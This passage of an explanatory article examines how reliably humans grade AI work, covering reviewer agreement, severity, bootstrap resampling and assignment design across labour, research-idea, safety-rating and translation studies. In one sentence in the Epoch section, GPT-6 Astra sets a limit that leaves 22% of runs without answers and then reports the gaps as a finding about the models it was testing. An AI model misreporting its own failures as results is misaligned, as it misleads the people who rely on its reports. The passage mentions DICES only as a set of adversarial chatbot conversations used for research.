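The seven models GDPval originally tested are now well behind the best ones. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article about the model's scores on a puzzle benchmark. Other groups have tested newer models on professional work, using stricter standards.

The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether an AI agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's and good enough for a client to accept, so the headline figure is a kind of win-or-tie rate. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index launched. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

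Evaluators should agree more often when almost every project fails. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time, but if they each accepted 15.8%, they would agree only 73% of the time. So if raw agreement fell as agents improved, that would be no reason to think the evaluators had become careless.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, without comparing each result to a person's. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models had one attempt at each of 11 tasks. The tasks included designing graphics, planning research and writing short reports. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored the results in *We tried to automate Epoch*, using a rubric based on what Epoch expects from employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

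Hong and colleagues count a score of 65% as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the same work from an employee. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing. The researchers had removed a basic charting task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably. Removing such tasks makes the average score lower than it would be for all of Epoch's work.

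*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers those two models and four others. None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

The October summary gives average scores for each model and type of work, but not for individual reviewers. Differences in how strictly reviewers grade could matter more here than in GDPval, because there is no second deliverable to cancel them out. They probably didn't determine October's verdicts, since a model that meets 65% of the criteria would fail with almost any reviewer, but they will matter once models come close to meeting every criterion. If a deliverable deserves full marks on ten criteria, a reviewer who wrongly faults 2% of criteria would give it full marks 82% of the time, while one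 who wrongly faults 10% would do so only 35% of the time.

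## A difference in averages despite low agreement: researchers reviewing research ideas

GDPval's reviewers compared finished work, but reviewers of a research proposal judge a project that nobody has carried out, which leaves more room for disagreement. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), language-technology researchers reviewed such proposals without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. The reviewers agreed only slightly more often than chance about which ideas were good, yet on average they rated the model's ideas clearly more novel than the human ones.

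Forty-nine researchers, mostly PhD students, each wrote one idea for a new way of prompting language models, on a topic such as reducing social bias or improving code. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now long superseded, supplied 49 ideas on the same topics. It generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest. One of the study's authors picked the best of the system's ideas by hand to form a third group of 49. Some ideas were in both AI groups.

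A language model rewrote every idea in the same style. In a small check, experts who tried to spot the AI ideas were right half the time, no better than guessing.

The 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews, about 2.3 per idea, and spent an average of 32 minutes on each review. They scored ideas from 1 to 10 for novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality. On the novelty scale, a 5 meant that an idea differed too little from existing work for a new paper, and a 6 meant that it probably differed enough. Human ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty, AI ideas chosen by the system 5.64, and AI ideas picked by hand 5.81. For overall quality, the ideas chosen by the system averaged 4.85 and human ideas 4.68, which was not a significant difference.

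### What 56% agreement means

To measure agreement, Si and colleagues randomly divided each idea's reviewers into two halves. Ideas had so few reviews that a half was usually one person. They used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked whether the other half agreed. Over 20 random divisions, agreement averaged 56.1%, compared with 50% by chance. If the scores follow a normal distribution and agreeing means landing on the same side of the median, this corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.12 between the halves.

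The paper compares this with 66.0% for NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for language-model papers at ICLR 2024, two large machine-learning conferences. The NeurIPS organisers sent 882 papers to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 23% of them. The 66.0% comes from *The AI Scientist* (2024), which describes a system that writes and reviews research papers. It is the average of how often one committee accepted papers the other accepted and how often it rejected papers the other rejected.

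This measure differs slightly from the one Si and colleagues used. It includes borderline papers, which are harder to agree on than the top and bottom quarters, but a committee's decision draws on several people. Huang (2026) estimates in *The Review Lottery* that a NeurIPS paper usually had four reviewers. The committees accepted 206 and 195 papers, so by chance they would have disagreed on 35%. Kappa is therefore about 0.34, close to the 0.38 for HealthBench's physicians.

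The ICLR figure uses the same measure as the 56.1%, but ICLR papers typically had four reviewers, so each half contained about two people. Reviewers could also change their scores after reading each other's reviews and the authors' replies, and the public ICLR scores are the final ones. Si and colleagues plausibly suggest that ideas are harder to agree on than finished papers because there are no results to look at, but the extra reviewers and the discussion must explain part of the difference.

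### One review, one idea or one reviewer

Si and colleagues tested the AI system's lead in novelty three times, changing what counted as one data point:

| Data point | Number | AI lead in novelty | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 109 of AI ideas, 119 of human ideas | 0.80 | below 0.01 |
| Idea | 49 AI, 49 human | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Reviewer | 70 who scored both kinds | 0.94 | below 0.01 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference. Treating each review as a separate data point can make the p-value too small, because two reviews of the same idea are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general.

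Suppose there are two AI ideas and two human ideas, with ten reviews each. The AI ideas average 7 and 4, and the human ideas average 5 and 4. For every idea, half the reviewers score one point above its average and half one point below. The AI ideas lead by one point on average. If each review is treated as a separate data point, the standard error of this lead is 0.49, so the lead is barely statistically significant. But it comes entirely from one good AI idea. If each idea is treated as a single data point, the standard error is 1.58, and the lead could easily be luck. Collecting more reviews of these four ideas would keep shrinking the first standard error without showing anything about other AI ideas.

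Counting each idea once doesn't remove the effect of how strict its reviewers are. Suppose a strict reviewer gives every human idea a 4 and every AI idea a 5, while a lenient reviewer gives them 7 and 8. Both rate AI ideas one point higher. If the strict reviewer gets three human ideas and one AI idea, and the lenient reviewer gets one human idea and three AI ideas, the human ideas average 4.75 and the AI ideas 7.25. The gap grows to 2.5 points because the lenient reviewer graded more of the AI ideas.

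Comparing each reviewer's own averages for the two kinds of idea gives the correct lead of one point for both people. Unlike the Rasch model used on OpenAI's news summaries, this method doesn't require estimates of severity or require reviewers to score the same ideas. Each reviewer only has to score both kinds. In the real study, the lead was no smaller by this method, so differences in severity didn't create the lead.

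Counting by reviewer has the opposite weakness. If the same ten people had reviewed all four ideas in the first example, each could have scored the AI ideas about one point higher on average. That would look like overwhelming evidence, even though it depended on one good AI idea.

Si and colleagues therefore also fitted a model that allows for differences between ideas, reviewers and topics at the same time. In this model, the AI system's lead in novelty was 0.76 points, with a standard error of 0.33, compared with a standard error of 0.23 when counting by review. This is the most trustworthy of the estimates. The lead is still statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.4 points. The AI system's lead in excitement was significant when counting by review or by reviewer, but not by idea (p = 0.08).

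### A reliable average of unreliable scores

Novelty scores had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, more than twice the AI system's lead. If someone picked one review of an AI idea and one of a human idea at random, the AI idea would have the higher score only about 62% of the time, counting ties as half. But each group's average includes more than 100 reviews, so no single review affects it much. Reviewers' disagreements mostly cancel out as long as they don't depend on whether the AI system or a human wrote the idea.

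A preference that most reviewers share would not cancel out in the average. The AI ideas averaged 1,186 words and the human ideas 902, so if reviewers tend to find longer proposals more novel, length explains part of the AI ideas' lead in novelty. The human ideas also may not have been their writers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with theirs on the spot, and on average they ranked them around the top 43% of their past ideas.

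The average is much less informative about any particular idea. In the model that allows for ideas and reviewers together, the variance in novelty scores was 0.41 between ideas and 0.80 between reviewers. The total variance within each group was about 3.0, so roughly 14% came from the ideas and 27% from differences in reviewers' severity. The other 60% or so was mostly reviewers disagreeing about particular ideas and scoring inconsistently. Severity mattered far more here than in HealthBench, where it explained 2.4% of the variance. For ICLR papers, Huang estimates that quality accounts for 38% to 58% of the variation in scores, though this counts any agreement produced by discussion as quality.

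Suppose two reviewers give an AI idea an average of 7 for novelty. Based on these variances, the best guess for its average among a very large number of reviewers is only about 6, because high scores often come from lenient or unusually enthusiastic reviewers. Si and colleagues paid a $1,000 bonus to the writers of each of the five top-scoring ideas. Each idea had two to four reviewers, so which ideas won must have depended a good deal on who reviewed them.

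*Ideation Arena* (2026) also found low agreement but a stable ranking when experts compared research ideas from several language models. When at least two experts judged the same pair, they agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. (This is a different measure from the 56.1%.) Yet when the researchers repeatedly dropped half the experts, the resulting rankings of the models had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking. This test is somewhat lenient, because the votes in each reduced ranking also count in the full one. Comparing rankings from two separate halves of the experts would be stricter.

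### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the AI ideas led to better research by recruiting 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the original study. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from one of them. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the datasets but not the method. Then 58 reviewers, again without knowing where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

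| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost between 1.0 and 1.8 points more than the human ideas on all four scores, and each difference was statistically significant. The second set of reviewers may have been stricter than the first, but that would have lowered the scores of both groups. Comparing how far each group fell removes the effect of stricter reviewing, much as comparing scores given by the same reviewer does.

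Luck may have exaggerated some of the differences. The AI ideas that researchers carried out had first averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all AI ideas. The human ideas they carried out had first averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all human ideas. Because these scores depended so much on who reviewed the idea, new reviewers would probably have scored both groups closer to their overall averages even without any experiments. This could account for about a third of the difference in effectiveness, but it can't explain much of the difference in novelty, because both groups' novelty scores started near their overall averages.

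The second set of reviewers also had more to judge. Reviewers of the original ideas often assumed that a method would work, while reviewers of the finished projects could see whether it had worked and whether the experiments were rigorous. One AI idea included a plan for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's outputs, which a reviewer praised as a potential major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a model grader instead to save time and money, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained that there was no human evaluation. Researchers replaced planned human evaluations in six AI ideas and no human ideas, but excluding those six didn't change the conclusions.

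The result for the final scores again depended on the unit of analysis. Human ideas were significantly ahead in overall quality when counting by review (p = 0.01) but not when counting by idea (p = 0.18). The first test was also one-sided, so it could detect only a human lead, which makes significance easier to reach. Si and colleagues acknowledge they can't confirm that the human ideas led to better research.

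But the AI ideas' original lead did disappear. That lead was good evidence of how similar reviewers would score similar ideas, which is different from how the projects would turn out. Averaging over more reviewers would have estimated their opinion more precisely, but the average would still have included any optimism they shared about untested methods.

The original scores also poorly predicted how individual ideas would do. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after the experiments was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. However, ideas accounted for only about 8% of the variance in overall scores in the original study, so with two or three reviews each, noise would limit the correlation to about 0.4 even if reviewers' shared opinion predicted the later scores perfectly. The samples are also so small that each correlation has a margin of error of more than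 ±0.4. These scores were too unreliable for choosing projects, but a larger panel of reviewers might have predicted the results better.

### Unstated criteria and changes of mind

Experts may disagree partly because they use criteria they don't state. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals. Three of the experts came from language-technology research and six from the IT industry. The proposals came from a competition that Hirota, Ohkuma and colleagues (2025) describe in *Overview of PBIG Shared Task at AgentScen 2025*. Entrants' systems turned patents into ideas for products that a company could launch within three years. The experts scored six qualities, including technical validity, innovativeness and market size. Afterwards the experts described their backgrounds, explained their criteria for each quality and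 gave reasons for their scores on some examples.

Lin and colleagues then adjusted a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict each expert's exact scores, and tested it on 438 proposals. They first gave it only the expert's background, then added the expert's stated criteria. If the criteria described how the expert really scored, adding them should have improved accuracy. Accuracy rose by 2 percentage points for one expert, stayed the same for another and fell for the other seven, by as much as 13 points. When the experts' reasons were added as well, accuracy was still lower than with background alone for seven of the nine.

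Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words. This is possible, but the evidence is indirect. Their technique for adjusting the model came from work on changing individual facts, so it may be bad at teaching rules. They also collected the experts' criteria after the scores, and the experts' explanations may not match their reasoning when they scored. A more direct test would give one expert's written criteria to another and see whether their scores become more alike. Sometimes asking experts is enough to learn how they judge, as it was with psychiatrist C in the mental health study.

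Accuracy also varied by quality, averaging 36% for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness, the quality closest to novelty. Lin and colleagues think innovativeness is harder because it requires outside knowledge and value judgments. But random guesses on a ten-point scale would be right 10% of the time, so the model was probably scoring innovativeness consistently too high or too low. The 4% is therefore weak evidence of how predictable the experts were.

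To test whether experts agree with themselves, the study had them score some proposals again about three months after the original scoring. Of the new scores, 37.5% were the same, 37.5% were one point higher and 25% were one point lower. These percentages are all multiples of one-eighth, so they may come from very few scores. Still, if experts repeat their own scores so rarely, we can't expect a colleague to match them much more often.

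When reviewers change their minds in both directions, the changes tend to cancel out in an average, but a general drift towards higher or lower scores does not. Such a drift could create a false difference between two models if experts graded one model's outputs in spring and the other's in summer. Drift is unlikely to explain why the AI ideas scored higher for novelty, because reviewers scored both kinds of idea and had only a week to finish.

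## How many reviewers an average needs: the DICES safety ratings

The study of research ideas had 79 reviewers, enough for most of their individual quirks to cancel out. Many tests of language models have only two or three reviewers. Even if two people each grade hundreds of answers, their average may still be far from what other experts would have given.

### Three sources of error

Suppose R reviewers each grade the same N items. As in the intraclass correlation formula, each grade is the sum of an overall mean, the item's quality, the reviewer's severity and a remainder.

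In the average of all R × N grades, every reviewer's severity appears N times, so it has a weight of 1/R. The average therefore includes the mean of R severities, and if the reviewers are independent draws from a population of experts, the variance of that mean is the variance between reviewers divided by R. By the same reasoning, each item's quality has a weight of 1/N. The remainder is different for every grade, so there are R × N of them to average. The three parts are independent, so their variances add up:

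$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reviewer}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{RN}$$

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Suppose the standard deviations on a ten-point scale are 0.5 for reviewers, 1.5 for items and 1.0 for the remainder. The table shows what each part contributes to the variance.

| Design | Reviewers | Items | Remainder | Standard error |
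|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 reviewers, 200 items | 0.125 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.37 |
| 2 reviewers, 400 items | 0.125 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.36 |
| 4 reviewers, 200 items | 0.063 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.27 |

Doubling the items or the reviewers produces 800 grades, but only doubling the reviewers lowers the standard error much. Reviewers account for 90% of the variance in the first row because there are only two of them, even though they differ from each other far less than items do. Even with unlimited items, two reviewers would leave a standard error of 0.35. Reducing it to 0.1 would take at least 25 reviewers.

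An analyst who treated the 400 grades in the first row as independent would add the three variances to get 3.5, divide by 400, take the square root and report a standard error of 0.09, about a quarter of the right value. Counting each review as a separate data point created a similar risk in the tests on research ideas.

The formula assumes that every reviewer does the same amount of grading. In *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, Owen (2007) derives a general version that multiplies the variance between reviewers by the sum of their squared shares of the work. For four reviewers with equal shares, that sum is 4 × 0.25², or one quarter, as before. If one of them does 70% of the grading and the others do 10% each, the sum is 0.52, so the four reduce this variance no better than two reviewers with equal shares would.

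Owen's main example is a set of over 100 million Netflix film ratings, in which a small number of popular films received a large share of the ratings. By Owen's figures, the differences between films add as much uncertainty to the overall average as they would if there were only about 1,800 films, each with the same number of ratings.

### Comparing two models

When every reviewer grades both models' answers to the same requests, reviewer severity and request difficulty cancel out of the difference between the models, but reviewers' disagreement about the size of that difference does not. Suppose experts on average rate model X 0.3 points above model Y, but this gap varies between experts with a standard deviation of 0.3. About one expert in six would then prefer Y. With two reviewers, the average gap has a standard error of at least 0.21, however many requests they grade, and there is about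 an 8% chance that their combined ratings would favor Y. With eight reviewers, that chance falls to 0.2%.

### Two particular reviewers or experts in general

The standard error of 0.37 applies to claims about experts in general, because it describes how much the average would vary if someone repeated the test with two other experts and 200 other items. But if two partners at a law firm approve every memo before it goes to a client, the model only has to meet their standards, and their severity is not a source of error. The standard error for a claim about those two partners leaves out the reviewer term and is 0.12. This smaller figure doesn't support a claim about what lawyers in general think of the model.

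The calculations so far assume that the spread among experts is known, but two reviewers provide very little information about it. Suppose A's average is 7.0 and B's is 6.3. The estimated standard deviation among experts is then 0.7 / √2, or about 0.5. If experts' averages follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation runs from 0.2 to 16, which gives no useful upper limit on a ten-point scale. Close agreement between two reviewers would also be weak evidence that the spread is small. If the true standard deviation were 0.5, about one pair in nine would still have averages within 0.1 of each other.

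A confidence interval for the average opinion of experts has to allow for this. With only two reviewers, the interval extends 12.7 standard errors on each side instead of the usual two. The average of A and B is 6.65, with a margin of error of 4.4 points before counting uncertainty from the items. With ten reviewers and the same spread, the margin would be about 0.4 points.

An analyst who can't afford ten reviewers could use an estimate of the spread from a larger study of similar work, such as the 6.6 percentage points for HealthBench's physicians. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers are a random sample of experts. Two doctors from the same hospital may have learned the same habits, which would make their averages closer together than those of two doctors chosen at random.

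### Resampling the DICES ratings

Few published datasets have enough reviewers per item to test these ideas, but DICES does (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). Its smaller part contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. The reviewers were 123 people in the United States, recruited for a balance of ages and ethnic groups, and each rated the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations.

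They answered 16 questions about each reply with yes, no or unsure, such as whether it could lead directly to serious harm or incited hatred. A single yes counted as an unsafe rating. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 people whose work looked careless, for example because they had given every conversation the same label. Of the remaining ratings, just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

Because a single yes marks a reply unsafe, small differences in strictness can add up. If a reviewer has a 1% chance of wrongly answering yes to each question, independently of the other questions, that reviewer will call about 15% of harmless replies unsafe. With a 2% chance, the reviewer will call about 28% of them unsafe.

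Bootstrapping estimates how much a result depends on the sample by drawing many new datasets at random from the original one and recalculating the result each time. The same item or reviewer can appear more than once in a draw. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) bootstrapped DICES in two ways in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*.

The first method keeps each reviewer's ratings together. It draws a set of conversations and a set of reviewers, then uses each of those reviewers' ratings of all those conversations. If the draw includes several strict reviewers, the ratings are strict across the whole simulated dataset, as they would be if a real study happened to hire those reviewers.

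The second draws the conversations, then draws new reviewers for each one. One conversation may get strict reviewers and the next lenient ones, so differences in severity average out over the dataset. This would be realistic only if a new panel rated every conversation. For two reviewers and 200 items, with the standard deviations used above, it would give a standard error of about 0.12 instead of 0.37.

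Pandita and colleagues simulated two models from human ratings instead of testing real language models. They used one set of resampled ratings as the reference and another as "model A". They made "model B" the same way as A but randomly changed 30% of its ratings. For each conversation they took the most common rating, and they defined a model's accuracy as how often this matched the reference. Model A is better by design, so a good test should detect the difference.

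With 5,000 ratings, 40 for each of 125 conversations, the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 when the resampling kept track of reviewers and 0.019 when it didn't. Both are below the usual 0.05 threshold, so an analyst would reach the same conclusion either way. The choice mattered more when model B was closer to model A, with only 20% of its ratings changed. The difference in accuracy was then significant with 25,000 ratings if the resampling ignored who gave each rating, but it wasn't significant with any number of ratings tested, up to 50,000, if the resampling kept track of reviewers.

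The gap between 0.045 and 0.019 may be modest because averaging over 40 reviewers removes most of the effect of their differences in severity. With the standard deviations from the example, 40 reviewers and 125 items give a standard error of 0.16 if the calculation tracks reviewers and 0.14 if it ignores them. With two reviewers, tracking them tripled the standard error. Ignoring reviewers is therefore probably a more serious mistake in an ordinary test than it was in this one.

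A second dataset in the study, closer to ordinary practice, contains 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity. Five people rated each comment, and the same five rated all 20 comments in a batch. When the resampling kept the batches together, detecting the difference in accuracy took 2,500 ratings instead of 500. Pandita and colleagues tried only a few totals, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be from twofold to tenfold.

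They say DICES has 123 reviewers, a count that includes the 19 whose work Aroyo and colleagues rejected. If the simulations used those 19, careless work may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of resampling.

Resampling can't make up for a lack of reviewers. Owen cites a proof by McCullagh that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance when the same reviewers grade the same items. Resampling reviewers and items separately slightly overestimates the variance in large datasets, which is a fairly harmless error. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends this approach to data with more than two factors, such as reviewers, requests and models.

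With only two reviewers, however, the bootstrap underestimates the standard error. Half the time it draws the same reviewer twice, and on average it captures only half of the variance that comes from reviewers. In the example with 200 items, it would typically give a standard error of about 0.28 instead of the correct 0.37.

### More items or more grades per item

Researchers with a fixed budget must choose between grading more items and collecting more grades for each one. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) compares this to judging a restaurant, where a thousand people could each try one meal or 20 people could each try the same 50 meals. The table adds a third option, one critic who tries every meal. It gives the standard error of the average score for each option, using the same standard deviations as before.

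| Who does the grading | Grades per meal | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, one different meal each | 1 | 0.06 |
| 20 people, the same 50 meals each | 20 | 0.24 |
| 1 person, 1,000 different meals | 1 | 0.50 |

All three options use 1,000 grades. The best and the worst both have one grade per meal, so advice about the number of grades per item is incomplete unless it also covers the number of graders.

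The right number of grades per item also depends on what the researcher wants to measure. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated ratings based on five datasets, again comparing a model that matched human ratings with a degraded copy. When accuracy was measured against the most common human rating, one or very few grades per item usually gave the most reliable results. When the comparison covered the full range of opinion, such as a 60–40 split between safe and unsafe, more than ten grades per item usually worked better. A single grade can't show that people are divided. On at least one measure, 1,000 grades or fewer in total were enough for every dataset.

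For DICES, accuracy needed about 1,000 ratings, with one per conversation. A measure of the full range of opinion needed only 500, with 80 per conversation. But that covers only about six conversations, far too few to judge whether a chatbot is safe. Six were enough in the simulation because it degraded the weaker model equally on every conversation. A real model might be safe on most subjects but dangerous on medical ones. About 7% of DICES conversations are medical, so six chosen at random would include none of them about 65% of the time.

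Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, also found that the best balance between items and grades per item depends on the measure. They simulated numerical ratings and compared two models by how far each was from the average human rating. Even with 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 grades per item to detect the small differences they were looking for. When they instead counted the items on which each model was closer, adding items helped more than adding grades. Their explanation is that small changes in an item's scores usually don't change which model wins it. For example, if one model's error on an item is 0.10 and the other's is 0.12, a more precise estimate of 0.11 for the first changes its average error, but it still wins the item.

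Both of these studies treat the grades for different items as independent, as if nobody graded more than one item. The same researchers later tried to remove this assumption in the resampling study of DICES. Tracking which reviewer gave each rating raised the best number of ratings per conversation from 40 to 100 for a measure of average error in the shares of safe, unsafe and unsure ratings.

The exact numbers are less trustworthy than the general pattern. On DICES, with 30% of the ratings changed, *Forest vs Tree* needed 1,000 ratings to detect the difference in accuracy and did best with one rating per conversation. The resampling study needed 5,000 and did best with 40 per conversation, even without tracking reviewers. Both studies used the same data and measure, so the disagreement probably comes from how they simulated the ratings. *Forest vs Tree* drew them from a fitted statistical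 distribution, while the resampling study drew them from the real ratings. *Forest vs Tree* acknowledges that its advice has not been checked by collecting new ratings, which would have cost more than the researchers' laboratory could afford.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) studied professional translators' grades of machine translations and came to a different recommendation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, they advise giving each item to one reviewer so that a fixed budget covers as many items as possible. They wanted to rank translation systems by their average scores, and the variance formula supports their advice for that purpose. Suppose eight reviewers share 400 grades equally. The standard error of the average is 0.20 if 400 items get one grade each and 0.21 if 200 items get two each. The error from severity is the same in both cases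 because the number of reviewers doesn't change. Riley and colleagues caution that the balance may differ for other kinds of work.

With one grade per item, no two reviewers grade the same item. Giving a fifth of the items to a second reviewer, while keeping the eight reviewers' total within 400 grades, would create some overlap and raise the standard error only from 0.198 to 0.203.

### What non-experts' ratings leave open

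The DICES raters were crowd workers, not specialists in any field. Specialists might agree more because of their training, or they might have stronger and more varied opinions. Reviewer severity explained 2.4% of the variance in grades among HealthBench's physicians and about 27% among reviewers of research ideas, so its effect can be small or large even among experts. The reason for keeping each reviewer's grades together also applies to experts, but the p-values and the best number of reviewers from DICES do not.

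Hiring more crowd workers also wouldn't reproduce the judgment of experts, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the crowd's opinion. Aroyo and colleagues had in-house safety specialists label the same 350 conversations. One specialist labelled each conversation and a group of five checked the label. The specialists' label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of conversations. In 30% the specialists called the reply unsafe and the crowd called it safe, and in 4% it was the other way round. The crowd therefore called 26 percentage points fewer replies unsafe.

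The specialists aren't necessarily right in all of these cases. They write the guidelines that reviewers follow, so they may have applied a stricter definition of "unsafe" rather than noticed dangers that others missed. DICES has only one agreed specialist label per conversation, so it can't show how often specialists working separately would disagree.

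## Who grades what: professional translators in machine translation tests

In DICES, specialists and crowd workers labelled in different ways, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. Machine translation allows a cleaner comparison, because professional translators and crowd workers have graded the same translations on the same scale. Many of these translations come from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a public contest every year. With ten or more systems to compare, the organisers must decide which reviewer grades which system's output, and a poor assignment can change the ranking.

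### Marking errors

Reviewers who use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) mark errors instead of choosing a score. In the version that Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) describe in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, reviewers highlight each error, name its type and say how serious it is. A major error is a real mistake in translation or grammar, a minor one is a small imperfection, and a neutral one is purely a matter of opinion. A formula then adds up points for the errors in each segment, usually a sentence.

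| Mark | Points |
|---|---|
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral | 0 |
| Whole segment too garbled to mark | 25 |

Lower scores are better. Reviewers mark at most five errors per segment, and a major error counts 5 points, so the maximum is 25. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling systems apart.

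MQM shows where a score came from, but it doesn't make reviewers equally strict. If two reviewers highlight the same three errors, one who calls them all minor gives a score of 3, while one who calls two of them major gives 11. Riley and colleagues, who collected MQM grades from professional translators, suspect that differences in strictness explain most of the gaps between their reviewers.

In *Using Model Disagreement to Identify Unstable Regions in MT Evaluation*, Iakivchuk (2026) argues that the grades given to translations reflect competing but consistent ideas of what makes an error serious. Iakivchuk trained a language model on part of a set of 34,192 professionally graded segments to predict whether a segment had a major error, only minor errors or none. Iakivchuk then split new segments into those the model got right and those it got wrong, and trained another model on each group.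 Each of these models did far better on its own group than on the other. The model trained on the wrongly predicted segments was right 53% of the time on its own group and 15% on the other.

This is weak evidence for competing ideas. In the wrongly predicted group, the reviewer's grade is always one of the two that the first model didn't predict. A model that learned to rule out the first model's answer and guess between the other two would be right about half the time, even if the unexpected grades were simple mistakes.

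### Professionals and crowd workers

Freitag and colleagues regraded translations from the 2020 contest, from English into German and from Chinese into English. They included human translations among the ten "systems" for each language pair. Six professional translators per pair used MQM, while another six professionals and a crowd scored the same translations from 0 to 6. These are some of the average scores for Chinese to English, with ranks in brackets:

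| Source of the translations | Crowd | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Human translator A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) |
| Human translator B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) |
| VolcTrans | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) |
| THUNLP | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) |
| Online-B | 4.83 (10th) | 3.89 (10th) |

Both groups used the same scale, so the scale can't explain the difference. The crowd's ten averages were all within 0.28 points of each other, so some of their ranks may be due to chance. But only the professionals put a clear gap between the human translations and the best machine translation. The professionals who used MQM also ranked every human translation above every machine translation, in both language pairs.

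The contest's own ranking, based on grades from crowd workers, had put translator B last of nine sources. But the crowd workers had also graded a different subset of documents for each system, so the choice of reviewers may not account for the whole change in ranking.

Reviewers' qualifications seem to matter even when the task is the same. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared WMT's reviewers with a better-qualified group who marked errors in a nearly identical set-up. The better-qualified group marked 3.34 errors per segment, compared with 0.65 for WMT's reviewers, and typically spent about two and a half minutes on each segment instead of 34 seconds. They may also have been stricter, but the extra time suggests that they checked more carefully.

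Another way to catch missed errors is to have a second reviewer change, delete or add to the first reviewer's marks, as in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025). The second set of marks is then not independent of the first, so agreement between the two would look too high, as it may have for the MT-Bench voters who saw GPT-4's explanations.

### How assignment creates a false difference

Suppose reviewer A scores every translation one point above its true quality and reviewer B one point below. Systems X and Y are equally good. A grades 80% of X's translations and 20% of Y's, and B grades the rest. The average error in X's score is

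$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = +0.6$$

and the average error in Y's score is −0.6. X appears 1.2 points better than Y. This false gap is the two-point difference in severity multiplied by the difference in A's shares, which is 0.6. Grading more translations in the same proportions wouldn't shrink it, and would make X's lead look more certain.

If reviewers A and B each grade half of each system's translations, the score gap caused by A's severity disappears, but only if A is harsher than B by the same amount on every text. Suppose A is one point harsher on social media posts and equally strict on news. If A grades system X's posts and system Y's news, and B grades the rest, each reviewer still grades half of each system's work, but X loses half a point relative to Y because A graded X's posts and B graded Y's.

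The solution is to have one reviewer grade every system's translation of the same document. Riley and colleagues call this "pseudo-side-by-side" grading, because the reviewer still sees one translation at a time. Freitag and colleagues used the same arrangement earlier.

### Would a second test give the same ranking?

Riley and colleagues tested how much the assignment matters using translations from the 2022 contest. Seven professional translators graded 15 English–German systems, and six graded 13 English–Chinese systems. Three reviewers graded every system's translation of each document, which produced nearly 140,000 segment grades.

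From these grades they simulated many smaller tests, typically 250 for each design, by choosing which reviewer's grades to use for each translation. They then measured the *stable ranking probability*, which is how often one test's findings hold up in another test of the same design:

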